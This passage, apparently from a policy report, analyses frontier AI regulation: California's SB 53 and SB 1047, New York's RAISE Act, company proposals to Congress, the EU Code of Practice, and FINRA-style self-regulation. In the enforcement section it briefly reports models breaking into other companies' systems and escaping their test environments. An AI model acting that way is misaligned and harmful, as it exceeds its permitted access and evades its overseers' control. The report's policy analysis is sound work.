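Real frameworks are rarely as clear as Birch's. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cyber capabilities. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were needed only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. In a dispute like this, a court has to interpret a text the defendant wrote, and ambiguity is likely to help the defendant.

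#### A company that weakens its framework

Birch could instead change "four weeks" to "an appropriate period". This is a material change, so Birch would have 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. Hiding the change would violate the law, but publishing it with a sentence claiming that shorter tests have proved sufficient would probably comply. SB 53 sets no minimum length for testing and gives no official the power to reject the justification. The 30 days also seem to run from the date of the change, so Birch could release a model under the weaker rule before the public learned of it.

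Birch could weaken its practice even more quietly by keeping the four weeks but replacing twenty experienced testers with two beginners. If the framework never described the testers, Birch would not have to publish the change. The company may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It must describe and justify what it removes, but outsiders might still not learn how many testers it uses.

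A company can also keep its stricter promises in a separate document. Mowshowitz reports on thezvi that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would presumably argue that the duty to comply covers only the Framework. The prohibition on misleading statements could still apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the prohibition, like the FTC's rules on deception, does not stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

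SB 53 is therefore much better at stopping a company from lying about its safety policy than at stopping it from having a poor one. The law is still useful because employees, journalists and legislators can object to published changes in the policy, and because it protects safety staff who report a serious danger.

### The duties that SB 1047 would have imposed

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also required each developer to write its own safety plan. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. Besides the shutdown mechanism, the yearly audits and the identity checks on cloud customers, two duties did not survive:

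- to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm.

These two matter most because they would have let a court judge the plan itself. Suppose Birch followed a poor framework exactly and its model then helped someone attack a power grid. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that a careful developer would have done more. Under SB 53, the only question is whether Birch did what it had written, although victims of the attack could still sue under ordinary liability law. SB 1047 also tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a violation that led to serious harm, a court could have imposed up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for a later violation.

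The objection to these duties had some merit. Courts usually decide what counts as reasonable care by looking at established practice, and in 2024 there was hardly any. A developer could fear that any precautions it had taken would look inadequate after a disaster. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, worried about being liable for changes they could not control.

Newsom gave a different main reason in his veto message. He objected that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost, though a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a risky setting. SB 53 still selects models by computing power and companies by revenue, so this objection does not explain why the duty of care disappeared. The simpler explanation is that the largest companies could accept having to publish and follow a plan.

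### New York's version

New York repeated California's experience in a few months. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The bill prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Brookings reports penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill's criteria for covering a model were computing power and a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

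Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

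The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely matches California's law. It has the same ten topics for a framework, the same revenue threshold, and the same finding that frameworks were already an industry best practice. It omits the earlier prohibition on unreasonably risky releases and reduces the penalties to a tenth of what they were. It also has no counterpart to California's whistleblower protections.

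New York made several parts of the model stricter. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California requires only a description of its approach. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. They must also file a statement naming their main owners and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the law. The department has broad rulemaking powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If it uses them to define how much detail is enough, New York would move partway towards the approval that Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. Birch's "appropriate period" might then violate New York's law while still complying with California's.

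The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal one. Singer and Phillips-Robins predicted in October 2025 that it would help supporters of the RAISE Act argue that New York should at least match California. It probably also helped the bill's opponents, because the industry could now ask New York to copy California's moderate law instead of asking for a veto.

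### The NIST framework as a legal defence

A legislature can also reward a company for following a recognised method. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide written with extensive comments from industry. The guide groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists the kinds of question an organisation should ask about a system, but doesn't define what counts as a passing result.

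Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave companies a legal reason to follow the NIST framework. The act required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. A company that discovered and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it followed the framework or a comparable one. Ohio had created a similar defense in 2018 for companies that suffer data breaches.

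The defence gives a company a reason to adopt good practice without officials having to demand it. It also leaves the burden of proof with the company, which has the records. But the defence is uncertain when the guide has no pass mark, because experts can easily disagree about whether a company followed it.

Colorado's version never took effect. The legislature postponed the act, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to start in January 2027. The new law focuses on notices, explanations and human review. It drops the general duty of care, so the NIST defence has lost most of its purpose.

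Texas still has a defence of this kind. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it finds the violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. Finding the violation through red-teaming is also a defence, whether or not the company follows NIST's guidance. Most of the prohibitions require intent, which is hard to prove, so few companies are likely to need the defence. Neither state wrote its defence with catastrophic risks in mind, so these defences have had much less effect on frontier developers than SB 53.

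### What the companies want from Congress

By 2026 some companies were drafting law themselves. Anthropic had long argued for transparency rules, but in June Amodei wrote that it was time for more binding regulation, modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. That autumn the company shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill builds on a policy framework Anthropic had published in June. The framework would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research.

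Much of the draft would extend California's approach to the whole country. Developers would test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

Unlike SB 53, Anthropic's draft would also let the government stop a model, but only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. SB 53 uses the same casualty and damage thresholds to determine which risks a company must write about.

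The requirement for a judge looks like a response to events in June 2026, when a private letter from the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. Under the draft, the department would have had to show a court that a few software flaws and one piece of exploit code created a near-term risk of the scale the draft requires. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is accurate, the department would surely have failed. The requirement could be a sensible protection against arbitrary decisions or too high a barrier, depending on how early a danger becomes visible. A judge can weigh evidence about an attack already under way better than evidence about a model that might make one possible next month.

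#### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei went considerably further than the draft. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants from federal law:

1. Companies would assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block its release, and also its training or internal use.
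3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

In the second principle, Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process that would prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, but he does not require a judge. The positions on state law also differ. The October draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In November, in a passage quoted on thezvi, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". The two positions are compatible if the draft overrides state law in only a few areas,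 but those areas are the ones that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover.

For the fourth principle, Amodei suggests requiring companies to wait before using a new model to help build its successors. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already imposes a wait on itself, but of only 14 days. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which Amodei called a very substantial delay in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic asks for a longer wait than it imposes on itself because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas a law would delay them all. Amodei makes the same point about safety when he writes that a single company's defection could endanger the public, and that nobody should trust self-regulation as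 a complete solution.

Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that they would bind an unwilling company. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta could not easily game. Birch's framework has the same weakness. Amodei's second principle addresses this weakness better than his first, because a government tester does not have to rely on what the company writes.

#### OpenAI's position

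In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would depend on a model's capabilities. Its requests included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, published a more philosophical memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. They argue for limits on how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They offer the memo as a starting point for shared safety standards, but do not propose a statute or say who would enforce the limits. Legislators could turn OpenAI's September requests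 into clauses fairly quickly, but to do the same with the November memo, they would first need a way to measure how far a model's abilities exceed a person's.

#### The rival bills

None of the bills before Congress had become law by early December 2026. Tam describes several bipartisan proposals with different combinations of independent audits, incident reporting, evaluations before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems. All the pending bills, including the FRONTIER Act and the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, will lapse in January, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

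Other legislators think the companies' proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Unlike his proposals, which would regulate the pace of development, the Sanders-Casar bill would set a fixed limit, which makes it closer to the OpenAI memo than to anything from Anthropic.

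The Democratic victories in November made a federal law more likely, but President Trump can still veto one. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so even a united Democratic party would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate.

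## The EU Code of Practice and the company policies written to meet it

While Congress debated federal rules, developers selling in the European Union already had to obey the AI Act, which describes their duties in a few general sentences. A separate Code of Practice gives the details. Independent experts drafted it with the companies' help, and each company can choose whether to sign it. This is a form of co-regulation, backed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, through its AI Office.

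### The duties behind the Code

Article 53 of the AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the main duties: keeping technical documentation, informing the companies that build products on the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the models pose a systemic risk.

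A model with systemic risk is, roughly, one of the most capable models on the market, with the potential to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 also requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

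A company could interpret "assess and reduce" as requiring a weekend of testing or a year of it. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice to specify the details until European standards bodies write formal technical standards.

### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. By the European Commission's count, more than 1,400 people from companies, universities, civil society, rights holders and member states took part, sending in over 1,600 written submissions and attending 40 workshops. Nine of the experts wrote the safety chapter, three as chairs and six as vice-chairs. The chairs were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One vice-chair, Daniel Privitera, had also been a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*.

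Participants did not have equal access. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the large developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most civil society groups were limited to written comments and crowded online meetings. The chairs had a practical reason to meet the developers separately, since only the developers knew what a given test would cost them. But the separate meetings also gave the companies that the Code would constrain a better chance to argue against particular clauses.

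The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this was three weeks before the legal duties began. The drafts generally did not attribute changes to particular participants, so the order of events is the main evidence of who caused each change.

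The most visible change was to the list of risks. The third draft required companies to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights were on a second list, which companies could consider but did not have to assess. Civil society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. Under the final text, companies must look for risks to fundamental rights in every model, though they can conclude that there are none on a systemic scale. They must always assess the original four risks.

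Companies objected most strongly to outside testing. Early in 2025, Google and Meta complained that drafts of the Code went further than the Act, and Google cited compulsory outside testing as one example. The final Code keeps the requirement but exempts a company if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The drafters also took a good deal from the companies' existing policies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with what developers had already published, and found precedents from at least five companies for most of them. When Anthropic decided to sign the Code, it said that the Code's safety frameworks would build on the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy.

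### What a signatory promises

A company that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) agrees to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. The framework must define and justify the company's criteria for acceptable risk, including tiers of risk, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. The company must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, a forecast that few companies had volunteered before.

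Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the Code identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories base their decisions to develop, release or use a model on the outcome. SB 53 contains no such rule. The Code's provisions on halting development also go further than what several companies had offered in their own frameworks.

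The company still chooses its own criteria. It must defend them to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't set a number of deaths or a rate of successful attacks that would make a model unacceptable.

Signatories also promise that their frameworks will be "state-of-the-art". Company practice therefore continues to influence the rules, because a better method invented by one developer can become what officials expect of the others. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on rivals wanting to imitate a good practice, whereas under the Code the AI Office can ask them why they have not. However, a developer might hesitate to publish an expensive new safeguard if it expected the AI Office to ask for it every time.

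### One company that signs and one that does not

Suppose two developers, Cedar and Elm, each have a model with systemic risk that they plan to sell in Europe. Both must notify the Commission about their models and meet the duties in Article 55, but only Cedar signs the Code.

Cedar has to finalize its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. After that, the AI Office mostly checks whether Cedar is doing what the Code describes. If Cedar's framework calls for outside testers and Cedar hires them, officials have little reason to ask whether another method would have been better.

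Elm, which refused to sign the Code, has to explain its whole approach. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis comparing a company's own measures with those in the Code, so the Code is still the standard Elm is measured against. If Elm tests its models only with its own staff, for example, it must show why this satisfies the law as well as outside testing would. The Commission also warns that companies in Elm's position may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

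Signing was more advantageous in the first year. The AI Office promised that, until 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. That concession has expired. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines, and the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

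Both companies face the same maximum fine of 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Cedar and Elm each earn €20 billion a year, either could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum penalty for a company of that size is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe, which could cost more than the fine.

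Cedar may withdraw its signature at any time. It would still have to comply with Article 55, and would then have to prove its compliance in the same way as Elm.

### Whether the Code gives a presumption of conformity

Suppose Cedar follows the Code exactly and its model still helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Accounts of the Code differ on whether Cedar could argue that it must have obeyed the law because it followed the Code. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for instance, states that regulators "will assume" that companies following the Code meet the Act's requirements.

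The text of the Act supports a weaker reading. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, companies may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The same paragraph grants the presumption of conformity only to companies that comply with such a standard. The Code's list of objectives also includes a warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

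With a presumption of conformity, Cedar would only have to show that it had followed the standard, and the Commission would then have to prove that Cedar had broken the law anyway. Following the Code gives Cedar good evidence of compliance but does not shift the burden of proof. The difference will seldom matter while the Commission concentrates on checking adherence to the Code, but it would matter after an accident, when officials might decide that one of the Code's measures had been too weak for the model involved.

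On 1 August 2025, the Commission found that the Code met the Act's requirements for adequacy, according to Digital Policy Alert. That finding did not create a presumption of conformity. Article 56, quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, separately allows the Commission to approve a code by a formal implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act does not attach a presumption of conformity to that approval either.

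### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 initial signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The decline matters little for safety as long as the most capable developers stay. No large Chinese developer is on the list.

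xAI signed only the safety chapter. It objected that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright chapter an overreach. It must therefore prove in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Google signed everything but complained that the rules could slow the release of models in Europe and expose trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the Code. PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* reports that Meta cited legal uncertainties. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also argued that the Code went far beyond the Act. The Commission maintains that the Code creates no new obligations. Meta's objection has some basis, since the Act never mentions forecasts of risk tiers or a two-week deadline. But a company that dislikes these measures can offer others, so Meta's refusal left it with more to explain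 under the same law.

Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Meta's refusal shows that they had a choice, although the prospect of extra scrutiny made refusing less attractive.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office could interview the companies' staff during investigations, and it opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts had already met for the first time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls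 on tech giants*.

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Companies that reply with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risk a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office.

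In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The article may have merged two sets of replies, since Mondaq's more detailed account links that number to copyright and training data. If Mondaq is right, the number of developers questioned about catastrophic risks is not public.

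etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German technology site Heise, linked the requests to incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. A Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure test environments of its own and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. If it completes them, it will have something that the American institute lacks, because the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself when a company's answers are insufficient.

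None of these steps is a finding that a developer broke the law. The Commission sent another group of requests on 2 December, the day an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that these requests went to app stores, Google Search and Meta under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The most serious powers over frontier models, to fine a developer or withdraw a model, remain untested.

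### A second policy for the regulators

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found two jurisdictions with rules on company safety frameworks, the EU and California. OpenAI and Anthropic each kept their existing policy and wrote a second document for regulators, rather than rewriting the policy to satisfy both jurisdictions.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, about nine weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The document is both the framework that OpenAI must follow under California's SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller framework that goes to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework, which dates from before either set of rules applied, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as the foundation of the company's approach.

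| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Dangers with set levels | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control |
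| Danger without set levels | Persuasion dropped from the tracked dangers | Harmful manipulation, described as "exploratory" |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| When safeguards apply | Before release at High, and during development at Critical | Whenever needed to keep the remaining risk acceptable |
| Board oversight | A committee of the main board | The same committee, and the board of OpenAI Ireland for EU purposes |

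The 2026 document covers more kinds of harm and much smaller disasters than the 2025 one. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage would count as severe under the new document but fall far short of the old threshold. But the cyber levels hardly changed. Tier 3 uses almost the same words as the old Critical level, so Astra, which OpenAI declared Critical in September, would presumably belong in Tier 3.

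The Frontier Governance Framework is less definite about safeguards than the older Preparedness Framework. The older framework requires a High model to have certain protections by the day of its release, so an outsider can ask whether it did. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent rule for each tier. In it, OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI judges what is acceptable. The version that the AI Office receives may be more specific.

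This could affect disputes like the one between the Midas Project and OpenAI over the wording of the Preparedness Framework. In a similar dispute today, OpenAI could reply that SB 53 binds it to the Frontier Governance Framework, where the promise is vaguer. But the newer document is stricter in another way, because it has no clause allowing OpenAI to lower its requirements when a rival releases a dangerous model.

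OpenAI writes in its public document that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. The Code requires outside evaluation of a model with systemic risk unless an exception applies. OpenAI may well intend to follow the Code, but readers of its document would not learn that outside evaluation is more than an option.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said it was for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", without naming the EU Code. The framework covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's description also included harmful manipulation. The company did not explain the addition, but manipulation is one of the four dangers in the Code and is not in SB 53, so the EU is the most likely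 cause.

Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law. However, its legal compliance framework now covers a broader range of risks than the policy does. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Only the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and manipulation, although Anthropic studies cyber risks separately.

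#### What became binding

Neither law made the companies' original policies binding as a whole. In California, only the framework that a developer designates for SB 53 is binding. In Europe, the duties in Article 55 bind every developer that sells a model with systemic risk there. The Code is the accepted way to meet those duties, and breaking it is evidence of a violation rather than a separate offence.

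Anthropic has withdrawn its 2023 pledge to pause work, but as a signatory of the Code it still promises not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable. This promise is looser than the old pledge because Anthropic sets the criteria and could leave the Code. But Anthropic must defend those criteria to an authority that can demand documents and test the model, powers that nobody outside the company had under the 2023 pledge.

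### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can govern companies far outside Europe. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) explains that a company that sells in a large, strictly regulated market may find it cheaper to follow the strict rule everywhere than to make two versions of its product, even if other countries don't copy the law. The effect depends on whether the company can divide its product or its conduct by market. A factory that makes one chemical for the whole world will probably meet the strictest standard, but an employer can pay different minimum wages in different countries.

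The drafters of the safety chapter hoped for this kind of influence. In their statement on the final text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they called it a possible starting point for "global standards". Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, had co-written a 2022 report that predicted a Brussels effect for parts of the AI Act.

Training and testing a frontier model is expensive, and a developer would gain little from testing for biological risks only on behalf of its European customers. Paperwork, legal responsibility and release dates can differ by country at modest cost. The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic fairly closely follow this division between what is hard to vary by country and what is easy.

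| Change | Where it applies | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Worldwide | The companies' earlier policies, later reinforced by both laws |
| Listing harmful manipulation as a severe risk | In documents that cover all markets | The EU Code |
| Counting harm from 50 deaths or $1 billion | In OpenAI's document for all markets | California |
| Deciding every six months whether to update a model's safety report | Models subject to the AI Act | The EU Code |
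| Oversight by the board of OpenAI Ireland | Europe | The AI Act and the Code |
| Giving officials an unredacted framework | Europe | The EU Code |

Of the changes described here, only the one on harmful manipulation reaches beyond Europe and seems to come from the EU alone. It has had little visible effect at OpenAI, which believes that monitoring after release addresses these risks better than testing before it. Most of the worldwide testing began as company policy, so at most the EU has made it harder to abandon. California requires much of the same, and its law applied to Anthropic's document before the EU's did. Bradford's theory does not help to separate the effects of the two laws, because a company facing two similar laws would write one document for both, even if either law alone would have led it to write one.

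Companies meet some European requirements only where EU law applies, even though the information would be useful elsewhere. OpenAI promises to review whether its safety reports are out of date only for models covered by the AI Act, although American users have the same interest in this as European ones. Other EU laws have similar results. In February 2026 Anthropic published its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, which describes how it detects abuse of its services, because that law required it.

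A developer can also respond to strict rules by keeping a product out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time was about privacy law, but a company that dislikes an order from the AI Office could do the same. If the Commission requires a stronger safeguard inside a model, the developer will have to decide whether to add it for users worldwide, maintain a separate European version or leave the market. The first requests for information have not yet forced any developer to make that choice.

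## Industry-run regulators and independent auditors

Under the EU Code, companies help write the rules and a public office checks whether they follow them. Several American proposals from 2026 would leave most of the checking to industry as well, through a body the companies fund. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms in the United States. Some states have turned to independent auditors, who check one company at a time.

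### What FINRA does

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public supervisor. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains how the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this. Brokerage firms must join FINRA to trade securities. FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and staff supervision, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Major revisions go out for public comment and often take a few months. Minor ones take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

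FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. They can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently expel it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

A trade body has none of these powers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share research and good practice. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except xAI now belongs to it. Members can ignore the Forum's advice or leave, and xAI can still sell its models without joining.

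Under California's SB 53, Birch, the invented developer that cut its outside testing from four weeks to one, could avoid breaking its promise next time by promising less. A body like FINRA could instead require every member to test for four weeks. Birch could not change that rule alone, and if it broke the rule, it could lose the right to offer the model, which is much worse than a $1 million fine. Its rivals would have to wait four weeks too, so Birch would have less reason to cut the test short.

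### The proposals of 2026

In April, Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed that Congress require AI companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory organisation. The Frontier Model Forum would serve as that organisation, and a new federal agency would approve its rules. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the developer would have to complete further safety tests before release. If it released the model anyway, the organisation could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the organisation did nothing.

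In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. Google's used the FINRA structure under the name "FARO", according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compared memos by the heads of the three companies. All three wanted independent testing of frontier models before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance, but they disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that they wrote these memos during the same five weeks that Washington twice restricted or delayed frontier models. A body with published rules must have looked attractive to companies that had just dealt with private letters and telephone calls.

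Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, published his own plan on 14 July. Industry would fund a standards body whose board included independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would decide which models counted as frontier models and test them, working with government laboratories on national security. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, models could be required to pass them before being distributed in the United States. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives the testing period as at least 30 days before release, while the Council on Foreign Relations gives it as up to 30 days.

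Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing. The new regulator would report to the SEC.

| Proposal | Public supervisor | What would be compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | A new federal agency | Membership for large developers, tests before release, and obedience to the body's rules |
| Google's FARO, June | A federal supervisor, as for FINRA | Standards that models, including foreign ones, must meet before release; enforcement left open |
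| Hassabis, July | Federal supervision | Nothing at first; later, testing before distribution in the United States |
| Treasury-backed plan, July | The SEC | Details not public |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, September | None | Nothing by law |

The companies have begun to build only the last of these. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's 12 September essay called on companies to coordinate. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight.

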